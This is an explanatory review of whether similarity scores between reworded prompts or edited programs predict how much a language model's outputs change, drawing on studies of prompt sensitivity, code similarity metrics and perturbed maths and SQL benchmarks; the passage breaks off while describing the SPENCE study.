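# Does semantic similarity between input variants predict how robust a language model's outputs will be?

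## What is being predicted, and what would count as predicting it

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and people use them to answer questions, write code and grade the work of other models. Their output depends on the wording of a request as well as its meaning. For example, someone who wants a model to judge whether a chat reply is clear could ask "Is the response understandable?" or "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five wordings of this question, including these two, on five models. The same reply could pass under one wording and fail under another, and agreement between the wordings averaged 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

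A natural conjecture is that the more similar an input variant is to the original input, the less the model's results should change. An input variant is a changed version that the model receives in place of the original. To test the conjecture, one can give each pair a similarity score, a number for how alike the two are, and check whether the results change less as the score rises. The score can be computed from their words, their structure, a judge's rating or their embeddings (lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related ones lie close together).

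A score that predicted how much a rewording changes a model's output would be useful to testers. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, which receives the same request in hundreds of phrasings. The bank needs to know which of them alter the reply, but running them all costs money, and somebody has to grade the answers. With such a score, a tester could pick out the variants most likely to cause trouble and estimate the risk of a new message template without running the model. The score could also serve as a filter. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) already uses a similarity threshold to check that rewordings keep the original intent. Passing that check does not show that the model will treat the rewordings the same way, and Cavanagh and colleagues see no reason to expect the usual distances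 between input embeddings to predict this, since they take no account of the model that reads the prompt.

### Changes that keep the meaning

A perturbation is the change that turns the original into the variant, such as a typo, a paraphrase, or a renamed variable in a program. The hypothesis is interesting only for perturbations that preserve meaning, since changing what a question means can change its correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a system for rerunning standard benchmarks with altered prompts, gives a usable criterion. A perturbation preserves meaning if the expected correct answer stays the same and the question loses no information needed to reach it. Typos, extra spaces, and a row of quotation marks around the prompt can all satisfy this criterion.

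They checked the criterion on the four perturbations most likely to break it (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words). A model acting as judge found five failures in 2,400 pairs. Splitting the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between two quantities ambiguous. Such small edits would barely change a similarity score computed over the whole question. A pair can therefore have a very high score and still fail the criterion, which is yes-or-no and depends on the task.

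The criterion is hard to apply when a request has no single correct answer. In a hypothetical case from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, then asks the model to walk through the scan as if for a medical trainee. Li and colleagues treat the two requests as the same task. One might reasonably think the trainee should get a longer answer, in which case some of the change in output is appropriate.

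### Four kinds of deviation

Researchers use at least four measures of how much a model's results change. The most common is the drop in accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on the originals minus the share on the variants. For example, when Romanou and colleagues scattered runs of extra spaces through the questions, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 78.6% to 72.2%.

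The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes between original and variant. It can be high while accuracy stands still. Imagine ten questions, of which a model gets the first seven right. After rewording, it gets questions 1 and 2 wrong but questions 8 and 9 right, and the other six come out as before. Accuracy is 70% both times, yet four answers in ten have flipped. In general, if rewording loses *L* correct answers and gains *G* out of *n*, accuracy changes by (*G* − *L*)/*n*, whereas the share of questions that switch between right and wrong is (*G* + *L*)/*n*. Losses and gains cancel in one and add up in the other. (A wrong answer that turns into a different wrong answer is a flip too, though neither formula registers it.)

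Real models behave much like this. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) added a single space to the beginning or the end of prompts for eleven classification tasks. Either change altered more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions, while accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.5% in one case and 78.4% in the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models carefully checked paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points. To find changes that overall accuracy could hide, the paper compared the label of each original answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) with the most common label across all wordings of that question, and called any difference a mismatch.

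Their most striking case is a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote over the wordings, but the mismatch rate was 23.12%, or 89 questions. The published rates imply that about 22 correct answers were lost and about 22 gained. The other 45 or so mismatches were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so they didn't affect accuracy. A score that perfectly predicted the change in accuracy would have predicted zero here and missed all 89 mismatches.

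When free-form replies have no answer key, researchers measure the distance between outputs instead. Li and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding and take the cosine distance between replies to different wordings. This distance reflects tone and structure as well as content, so two replies that give the same advice in different styles are some distance apart.

The fourth measure looks at the model's probabilities before it has written anything. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece, and this is its next-token distribution. The usual way to compare two such distributions, *p* and *q*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions coincide. Since it depends on which of the two comes first, Cavanagh and colleagues average both directions:

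sKL(*p*, *q*) = ½ [KL(*p*‖*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*)]

Divergence and flips can rank the same rewordings in opposite orders. Suppose a model can only say yes or no and always gives the likelier answer. If rewording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.60, the symmetric divergence is about 0.27 and the answer remains yes. If rewording moves it from 0.52 to 0.48, the divergence is only about 0.003 but the answer flips. A small change near the boundary matters more to the user than a large one far from it, and the tester can't tell from the similarity of the two prompts how close the model is to that boundary.

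The way outputs are measured can also create apparent deviation. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the reported sensitivity to scoring, because rigid matching marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it in an unexpected way. Variation between prompts shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. This method has its own weakness, given what Subasic and colleagues found about judges and wording, but a judge with one fixed prompt at least applies the same instructions to every variant.

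### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on the hypothesis consists of correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points on a plot of similarity against deviation follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient does the same with ranks in place of the raw values, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. Kendall's coefficient is the share of all pairs of points that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The choice of coefficient can matter because, for example, replacing a divergence with its square root changes Pearson's *r* but not Spearman's coefficient.

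The square of Pearson's *r* is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other explains, so a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance. The expected sign depends on how robustness is measured. If the hypothesis is right, similarity should correlate negatively with flips or accuracy drops and positively with agreement between answers.

Even a large coefficient may show less than it seems to. Four questions help to decide how much one can bear:

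1. Does it compare variants of one original, variants pooled over many originals, or averages of whole groups?
2. Do the similarity scores vary enough to rank anything?
3. How much does the output vary when someone runs the identical prompt twice?
4. Could a tester have computed the score before running the variant?

The hypothesis concerns variants of one input, so the most direct evidence is a within-item correlation, computed among the variants of each original and then averaged over originals. Pooling variants of different originals mixes in differences between the originals themselves. Suppose hard questions tend to be long. A typo changes a smaller share of a long question, so variants of hard questions would get higher similarity scores, and models may also change their answers more often on hard questions. The pooled data could then show more flips at higher similarity, even if the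 closer variants of every question flipped less often. Pooling can also produce a relation in the expected direction when no single question has one.

Romanou and colleagues supply a way to see how much is at stake. They record each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and split the variance of these marks in two:

total variance = variance of the questions' average marks + average variance within a question

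The first term is difficulty, and the hypothesis is about the second. A question adds nothing to the second term if the model answers it correctly under every perturbation, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

A group-level correlation relates the average similarity of each type of perturbation to its average deviation. It can overstate how well similarity predicts deviation for individual pairs, because averaging removes the scatter among them. Five types of perturbation may fall almost exactly on a line even though the score is nearly useless for any given pair. With only five points, a high correlation also arises fairly easily by chance.

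Subasic and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly and found a correlation of −0.11 between the similarity of their judge prompts and the agreement of the resulting verdicts. The hypothesis predicts a positive correlation. *r* squared is about 1%, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 16% of the time if there were no relation. However, the similarity scores ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95, while agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7. The result is good evidence that similarity can't predict agreement when the prompts are close paraphrases, but it is no evidence about what happens when similarity falls to 0.7, because the study included no prompts that dissimilar.

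Similarity scores also cluster near the maximum in *Brittlebench*, where the average cosine similarity between original and perturbed questions (1 when two embeddings point the same way) was 0.962, excluding paraphrases. Yet the perturbations had different effects. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, while adding five spaces instead left it unchanged. Small differences in similarity can still be informative if they are reliable, but showing that they are reliable takes a lot of data.

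Any claim about the effect of wording needs repeat runs of the same prompt as a baseline. Subasic and colleagues ran identical judge prompts five times with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, almost at zero. They found 89.8% overlap in the verdicts and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, the agreement between identical runs was 0.39. Across different wordings at near-zero temperature, agreement averaged 0.40 in their main table (elsewhere they give an aggregate of 0.24). A tester who had worked at the higher temperature without repeat runs could easily have attributed mostly random variation to the wording.

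Outputs can vary even more between runs on open-ended tasks. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to pick out the main themes in 1,000 customer comments, making the identical request ten times at the provider's default settings. Their measure of churn, which is 0 when two runs return the same themes and 1 when none match, was 0.765, as if two lists of five themes had little more than one in common. The figure depends partly on how strictly they match theme names, but a study of reworded requests on such a task would have to find churn well above it to show an effect of wording. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, they treat their within-question variance as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Noise also limits how strongly input similarity can correlate with output robustness, since no property of the inputs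 can predict the difference between two runs of the same input.

Scores also differ in when they become available. A similarity score from a separate embedding model needs only the two texts, so a tester can compute it before running the variant on the model under test. Other scores use the tested model itself. Cavanagh and colleagues compare a distance computed at the original prompt alone with distances that also require computation at the edited one. The latter may explain very well why an output moved, but they save little work, because the tester could simply have run the variant and looked at the result. Similarly, a cut-off chosen after seeing which variants failed is not much of a forecast unless it also works on questions that were not used to choose it.

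## How similarity between texts or programs is scored, and where the scores mislead

Most general-purpose similarity scores compare the characters, words, embeddings or structure of two inputs. Others are ratings by a second language model.

### Characters and words

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "enable security" into "disable security" takes three: replace two letters and insert a third. Three edits mean more in a short text than in a long one, so researchers divide by length, though not all in the same way. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *COSTRA 1.0*, used

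similarity = (|*s*₁| + |*s*₂| − *d*) / (|*s*₁| + |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the distance and |*s*| the length of a string. The two phrases have 15 and 16 characters, so they score (31 − 3)/31 = 0.90. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, divide the distance by the word count of the longer text. One word in two has changed, so the distance is 0.5 and the similarity is also 0.5. The formulas have different floors as well. Two equally long strings with nothing in common score 0.5 by the first formula and 0 by the second, so a figure like 0.8 means little without its formula.

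Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. It doesn't depend on word order, so "move money from savings to checking" and "move money from checking to savings" get the maximum score of 1.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, keeps some of the order by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The precision *p*ₙ is the share of the new text's n-grams that also occur in the reference text, where a repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU combines the precisions for several lengths:

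BLEU = BP · exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

The weights *w*ₙ set how much each length counts. The penalty BP lowers the score when the new text is shorter than the reference.

### Embeddings

The usual way to compare two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the embeddings' matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the numerator is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Each vector has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the cosine similarity is 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Some papers instead report the cosine distance, which is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 here. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, up to 3,072 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

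An alternative is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points, which is about 0.28 in this example. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(**a**, **b**), so both measures rank pairs in the same order. They can disagree only when the embeddings differ in length.

BERTScore compares two texts by their word pieces. It computes an embedding for each piece in its context, matches each piece to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities.

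### Syntax trees and data flow

Programs have a structure that text lacks. An abstract syntax tree represents a program as nested parts: a function contains a loop, the loop contains a condition, and the condition compares two values. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, set out several scores that use such trees. One of them finds the lowest total cost Δ of inserting, deleting and renaming nodes to turn one tree into the other:

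similarity = max{1 − Δ / max(*N*₁, *N*₂), 0}

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of nodes. Adding spaces around an operator doesn't change the tree, so the score stays at 1.

CodeBLEU adds data flow, a record of which values feed into which variables. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = *α* · n-gram match + *β* · weighted n-gram match + *γ* · syntax match + *δ* · data-flow match

CodeBLEU combines four scores using weights that add up to 1, and one of those scores gives extra weight to programming keywords. A related score, CrystalBLEU, leaves out the most frequent n-grams, because almost any two programs in the same language share phrases such as "for i in range". Embedding models for code include CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and CodeBERTScore applies BERTScore's matching procedure to code.

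Ebrahim and Joy tested how well similarity scores, including CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore, pick out copied student and competition programs at six levels of disguise. They report the chance that a copied pair outscores an independently written one, where 0.5 is random. For CodeBLEU this was 1.00 when only comments and layout had changed, 0.97 when the copier had renamed variables or functions, and 0.70 when the copier had replaced control structures with equivalent ones. For CodeBERTScore it was 0.84, 0.45 and 0.52 for the same three kinds of change. Independent solutions to the same task also behave the same way, so this isn't really a test of meaning. But it does show that edits that don't change a program's behaviour can lower its score a great deal, and that the edits that do this differ between scores.

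### Ratings by a language model

A tester can also show both inputs to a language model and ask how similar their meanings are, for example on a scale from 0 to 5. Frank and Afli compared such ratings from three open-weight models with human ratings on nine English datasets. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.83. Across the three models, the correlation fell from above 0.8 for texts of fewer than ten words to 0.64 for texts of twenty words or more, and many prompts are longer than twenty words.

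Similarity scores also depend on which model is the judge. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a correlation of only 0.33. Four larger models gave the same set of paraphrases average ratings ranging from 4.22 to 4.68, so a cut-off that suits one judge may be too strict or too lenient for another.

### Opposites that score higher than paraphrases

Embedding similarity can be higher for a sentence that means the opposite of the original than for a paraphrase. Barančíková and Bojar (2019) had twelve annotators rewrite Czech sentences in up to fifteen ways each, which gave 4,262 distinct sentences, and embedded them with LASER, a multilingual model. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.827 for paraphrases and 0.902 for sentences of opposite meaning. It was highest, at 0.945, for sentences in which the annotators had to change the meaning significantly with a minimal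 edit. For example, one original asked somebody to cancel a project and not waste state money. The minimal edit asked for the money to be wasted, and the Czech differed from the original mainly in lacking the negative prefix *ne-*.

Across the kinds of rewriting, LASER's average cosine similarity correlated at 0.934 with average edit similarity. This correlation is between group averages, so it may overstate the link for individual sentences, but it suggests that LASER's scores largely reflected how much of the original wording remained.

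LASER is an old model. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested newer ones on biomedical papers, news articles and US bills that came with summaries. They made superficial changes to each document, such as deleting every tenth character, and changes that damage its meaning, such as shuffling all its words. A good similarity score should rank the superficially changed version as most similar to the original, the summary next and the damaged version last. A score based on Levenshtein distance did best, with 0.333 out of 1. The best embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, got 0.319, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small got 0.011.

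These figures are hard to interpret because *SAGE* defines them in two ways. Its main text describes them as the share of documents for which the whole ranking was right, but its appendix describes them as the average success rate over three pairwise comparisons. Under the appendix's definition, a measure that always passed one comparison and always failed the other two would also get 0.333. The Levenshtein score was suspiciously close to this value on all three collections (0.335, 0.333 and 0.331).

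The ranking is also debatable. The main text gives negation as an example of a meaning-changing edit, but the appendix describes only shuffling words and sentences. A news article with its sentences shuffled arguably keeps more of the original than a summary of about fifty words, yet an embedding model fails the test if it rates the shuffled article as closer to the original. *SAGE* is decent evidence that embedding models don't separate meaning-preserving edits from meaning-changing ones as Goel and colleagues wanted, but weaker evidence that they misjudge meaning.

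### Small edits that change what a program does

Code allows a cleaner test, since running a program shows whether an edit has changed its behaviour. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared 18 similarity measures on text and code. For code, they started with programs that solved programming problems and passed the accompanying tests. They made 561 harmless variants by renaming variables, changing the layout or inserting code that never runs, and checked that these still passed. They made 561 broken variants by swapping operators (+ for −, or > for ≤) or altering the control flow, and confirmed with the same tests that the behaviour had changed. For text, they took short descriptions of programming tasks and automatically replaced words with synonyms, or inserted or removed a negation.

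Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, built a benchmark called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie") from 3,117 pairs of Python programs. In 2,652 of them, a tool had made a small change that could alter the program's behaviour. In the other 465, the second program was a faster version of the first, in most cases written by GPT-4. To measure how alike two programs really were, Dristi and Dwyer ran both on 1,000 to 2,000 automatically generated inputs and took the share of identical outputs. (Another tool, *DIFUZZI* (2026), automates this approach for Python and Java.)

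One example is a function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. Changing "!=" to "==" in one line gives a program with a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original and a functional similarity of 0.00. A rewrite that reverses the word and compares the two has a surface similarity of only 0.48 but always gives the same answer as the original.

The table shows average scores for unrelated pairs, pairs in which a small edit changed the meaning, and pairs with the same meaning. For text, the small edit is a negation, and the same-meaning pairs differ by synonyms. The CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU scores come from a separate experiment by Dristi and Dwyer on slow and fast solutions to the same problems.

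| Score | Input | Unrelated | Small edit, meaning changed | Same meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | text | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Nikiema and colleagues |
| OpenAI embedding | text | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Nikiema and colleagues |
| GPT-4o rating | text | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.72 | Nikiema and colleagues |
| CodeBERT embedding | code | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.998 | Nikiema and colleagues |
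| OpenAI embedding | code | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.82 | Nikiema and colleagues |
| GPT-4o rating | code | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | Nikiema and colleagues |
| CodeBLEU | code | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.49 | Dristi and Dwyer |
| CrystalBLEU | code | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.39 | Dristi and Dwyer |

The broken programs score as more similar to the original than the equivalent ones do on every code measure except GPT-4o's rating. This is probably because swapping an operator usually changes fewer characters than renaming variables or speeding up an algorithm. Dristi and Dwyer found direct evidence of this bias in 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs. An ideal score would be the same for every pair, but CodeBLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with surface similarity, and CodeBERTScore had one of 0.88.

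GPT-4o's ratings are better, though 0.62 is still high for a program that no longer works. Ratings also depend on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the broken programs an average of 0.80 with a simple prompt and 0.65 with one that included examples. These models are from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

Nikiema and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with code embeddings to cosine similarity, and report that Euclidean distance improves CodeBERT's results by 24 to 66%. The improvement is in pairs with different meanings, which got lower scores. But scores for harmless variants also fell, from 0.998 to 0.688, while those for broken programs fell only to 0.758. The broken programs were still rated closer to the original than the harmless variants were, so switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of edit.

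Their syntax-tree score seems to separate harmless variants from broken ones almost perfectly, with scores of 1.00 and 0.22. The 0.22 is surprising, since swapping an operator changes very little of the tree. In LoCaL, the altered programs had an average surface similarity of 0.92 on a measure that weights edit similarity and tree similarity equally, which would be impossible if their tree similarity were around 0.22. The two studies altered programs with different tools, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the 0.22.

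Dristi and Dwyer chose LoCaL's pairs because how similar the programs look doesn't match how similarly they behave, so error rates on LoCaL aren't typical of everyday code. They also showed that training can reduce these errors. CodeScore, a learned score, had an average error of 0.46 on held-out LoCaL pairs. Retraining it on LoCaL data alone cut this to 0.07, while its error on ordinary pairs rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

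### Embeddings that barely react to surface edits

Some code embeddings hardly move when an edit is only cosmetic. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, use an embedding model called CodeXEmbed to measure how original a program is, so they needed to know whether trivial edits would register as originality. They measured these cosine distances between programs that do the same thing:

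| Edit | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Renaming one variable | 0.0008 |
| Changing only the formatting | 0.0045 |
| Adding a short comment | 0.0075 |
| Lengthening the text from 184 to 801 characters with comments alone | 0.0333 |

For comparison, solutions that different language models wrote for the same task were 0.0813 apart on average. Renaming a variable moved a program about 1% of that distance, while adding the long comments moved it 41%.

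None of the edits in the table change what the program does. The table shows that some surface edits barely change CodeXEmbed's embedding, but this would also be true if the embedding barely changed for any small edit. To tell whether CodeXEmbed distinguishes edits that change the program's behavior from those that don't, one would also need the distance for an edit such as a swapped operator.

Other embeddings may treat renaming differently. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) made embeddings by averaging the final outputs of the code models Code Llama and StarCoder. A program whose variables and functions all had meaningless new names was further from the original than an unrelated program was. Shuffling a few lines broke the program but left it closer to the original than another correct solution to the same problem was. Renaming everything is a harsher test than renaming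 a single variable, so this result doesn't contradict *CreativeBench*. It does show how much the effect of renaming depends on the model and on the number of names that change.

Training on equivalent programs doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested detectors built to recognise programs that do the same thing. Rewriting the constants in one dataset lowered the CodeBERT detector's performance by 24.66 points.

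### Why a score can be good for search and poor for judging an edit

Most of the scores in the table separate unrelated inputs from related ones well. OpenAI's embedding gives unrelated descriptions 0.07 and everything else at least 0.72. CodeBLEU, which rates broken programs at 0.97, gives unrelated programs only 0.17. Search mostly needs this ability, because a search engine has to pick a few relevant documents out of many irrelevant ones. A page about disabling a firewall may even help someone who searched for how to enable one. *SAGE* found the same strength in its other tests. On retrieval from damaged documents, the best embedding model scored 0.457, against 0.280 for the best word-based or character-based score. On sorting texts into topics, the figures were 0.483 and 0.209.

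Search relies on differences in topic and wording, but an edited prompt shares its topic and nearly all its words with the original, so the difference between them may come down to one word. Suppose a 100-word request asks the model to "include" patients under 18. One variant replaces "include" with "incorporate", and another replaces it with "exclude". Both have a word-level edit similarity of 0.99 to the original, although the second reverses the instruction.

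Embeddings can have the same problem. If an embedding is the average of 100 word vectors, replacing one word moves it by only a hundredth of the difference between the old word's vector and the new one's. In real models, the replacement also changes the vectors of the surrounding words, so the shift can be larger, but averaging still dilutes it. Embedding models also often place opposites close together, because they learn from contexts and opposites tend to occur in the same ones (a light can be turned on or off).

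In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), CodeBERT's cosine similarity between functions with a security hole and their repaired versions averaged 0.9988, with a standard deviation of 0.0036, even though whether the program is safe depends entirely on the small part that changed. The paper takes such values as a sign that the score captures semantic proximity, and in one sense it does, since a repaired function still has the same purpose.

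### A score that misreads meaning, and a model that reacts to something else

A similarity score may fail to predict robustness for two reasons. The score may be an inaccurate measure of how close the meanings are, as when CodeBLEU gives 0.97 to a program that no longer works. Or the score may be accurate, but the model's output changes because of something else in the input.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) made two kinds of meaning-preserving change to benchmark questions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered performance across nearly all models and tasks, whereas changing the sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes improved performance. A similarity score that correctly rated all these variants as equivalent would not predict this difference. It would also not predict the effect of the quotation marks that lowered Qwen3-8B's score in *Brittlebench*.

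When a model changes its answer on a variant with a high similarity score, a tester can locate the problem by checking whether the correct answer changed too. If it did, the score didn't reflect a difference that matters, and the model may have been right to change its answer. If it didn't, the model is sensitive to a difference that shouldn't matter, and a more accurate similarity score wouldn't have predicted the change.

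A perfect measure of meaning couldn't predict robustness to strictly meaning-preserving perturbations, because it would give every variant the same similarity score of 1. If a score does predict which of these variants a model handles badly, it must reflect something other than equivalence of meaning, such as the amount of rewording, the layout, or small shifts of emphasis that don't change the correct answer.

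The surface bias of CodeBLEU or edit distance is a defect when testing whether a program works, but it could help predict whether a model will be robust to a harmless rewrite, though only if the model is sensitive to the same surface features as the score. Comparing the two inputs alone can't show whether it is, which is the reason to try distances between the model's hidden states, or distances weighted by how strongly the model responds.

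## Mathematics and database questions: accuracy that falls as the wording moves away

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from school mathematics problems and database questions. In both, models get fewer answers right as the wording differs more from the original. However, the originals come from public benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, and this may explain the decline better than similarity does.

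### New stories around the same calculation

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite 100 of them, changing the story but not the calculation. In the example given to those models, Susan bakes 100 cookies for her six nephews and her husband takes four. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds that four have spoiled. In both versions, each child gets (100 − 4) ÷ 6 = 16.

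The variants came from two kinds of prompt. One contained only the worked answer, and the model had to invent a question to fit it. The other contained the original question, and the model had to change the facts but keep the numbers. Automatic checks then removed variants with the wrong numbers, variants whose answer looked wrong, and near-copies. Human reviewers rejected about 4% of the rest, which left 685 variants.

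The similarity score is the cosine between the word counts of two questions. For example, "Tom has 5 red pens" and "Ann has 5 red cups" each contain five words and share three, so their similarity is 3/(√5 × √5) = 0.6. The score measures shared vocabulary, although Singh and colleagues interpret it as semantic similarity.

The study tested twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each ran at two levels of reasoning effort, for 14 settings in total. Each model answered every question at least five times, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the result.

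Accuracy was on average 2.29 percentage points lower on the 685 variants than on the originals, and the drop was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 settings. Singh and colleagues also grouped the variants by similarity to the original and plotted accuracy averaged over the models. Accuracy generally rose with similarity, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they give no correlation coefficient. The plot also pools variants of all 100 problems, so the trend could partly reflect differences between the problems.

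The main results show larger drops because of an additional filter. Three other models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) first tried each variant, and a variant that all three solved was kept only if its similarity to the original lay within a chosen band. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, 300 variants remained and the average drop was 4.02 points. When the filter removed every variant that all three models had solved, 111 remained and the drop was 12.00 points. The drop on those 111 is weak evidence about a typical new story, since the filter had selected them for being hard.

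This filter could itself make accuracy vary with similarity. With the 0.4–0.6 band, it keeps easy variants in the middle of the similarity range but removes them at the ends. Accuracy would then rise from low to middling similarity and fall again towards the top, even if similarity had no effect. Singh and colleagues don't state whether their plot uses filtered or unfiltered variants.

### Changing the names and numbers instead

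The same 100 problems appear in *GSM-Symbolic*, an older benchmark by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers, leaving the story mostly unchanged. Singh and colleagues also ran their 14 settings on these versions, on ordinary paraphrases, and on GSM-Plus, which mixes rewording with changed arithmetic and irrelevant sentences. The table shows average drops in accuracy relative to the original problems. The figures for new stories are from before the difficulty filter was applied.

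| Variants | What changes | Average drop (points) | Settings with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Wording | 1.17 | 0 of 14 |
| GSM8K-SEM | Story | 2.29 | 11 of 14 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers | 2.36 | 7 of 14 |
| GSM-Symbolic-SEM | Names, numbers and story | 4.02 | 14 of 14 |
| GSM-Plus | Various | 5.37 | 14 of 14 |

Shared vocabulary doesn't predict this order. GSM-Symbolic questions tend to share more words with the originals than the paraphrases do, yet the models' accuracy drops twice as much on GSM-Symbolic. The drop is about the same on GSM8K-SEM's new stories, which share far fewer words with the originals. Similarity scores from an embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, predict the order better. They are highest for the paraphrases, and their ranges largely overlap for GSM-Symbolic and GSM8K-SEM, which fits the almost equal drops on those two sets.

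GSM-Symbolic isn't a fair test of the hypothesis, because new numbers change the correct answer, but it does show how a small edit can make a problem harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, although either edit may replace only a few words. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the original study's 25 models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8. The altered questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which can make the arithmetic harder even when only one word changes, such as 7 to 700. After they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models.

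### Are the more distant stories harder?

In GSM-SEM the numbers stay the same, but the new story can still require more work. In one variant, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11 of it. In another variant of the same problem, Priya ends up with 1% of her $1,100, so the model has to calculate the $11 first. Singh and colleagues found that models often failed on variants that gave a quantity indirectly like this. Models also had trouble with variants that mixed dollars with cents or described a quantity as twice the previous one instead of stating it.

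An indirect statement probably shares fewer words with the original than a direct one does. If so, accuracy would rise with similarity because the closer variants need fewer steps. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added steps to problems, for example by adding a further price change and then a discount to a problem about a phone call. In every model they tested, such additions lowered accuracy and made it vary more.

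Rewriting can also make a problem easier. In one original problem, the task is to work out how much Watson earned in April from an hourly wage and a weekly bonus, but the number of weeks to count isn't specified. Models did better on a variant that mentions the four weeks of the month. This variant is less ambiguous even though its wording is further from the original, so effects like this would make accuracy fall less steeply as the wording moves away.

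Length may also contribute to the drop in accuracy. A longer story usually contains more words that the original lacks, which lowers the cosine similarity, and it also gives the model more to keep track of. Singh and colleagues don't control for length when they relate accuracy to similarity. A better comparison would use variants of the same problem with equal length and the same number of steps. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the slope is due to similarity.

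### Database questions ranked by distance

The second study concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A model receives a question in English and a description of the database, and must write a query that retrieves the answer. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the correct result.

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four public benchmarks. They gave GPT-5 the correct SQL query and the database description, and it wrote ten differently worded questions for that query. A parser then turned each question into a dependency tree, which records the grammatical relations between its words. The researchers counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original's tree into each paraphrase's tree, and ranked the ten from closest (1) to most distant (10). They also removed paraphrases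 whose embeddings were further from the original's than a hand-chosen threshold.

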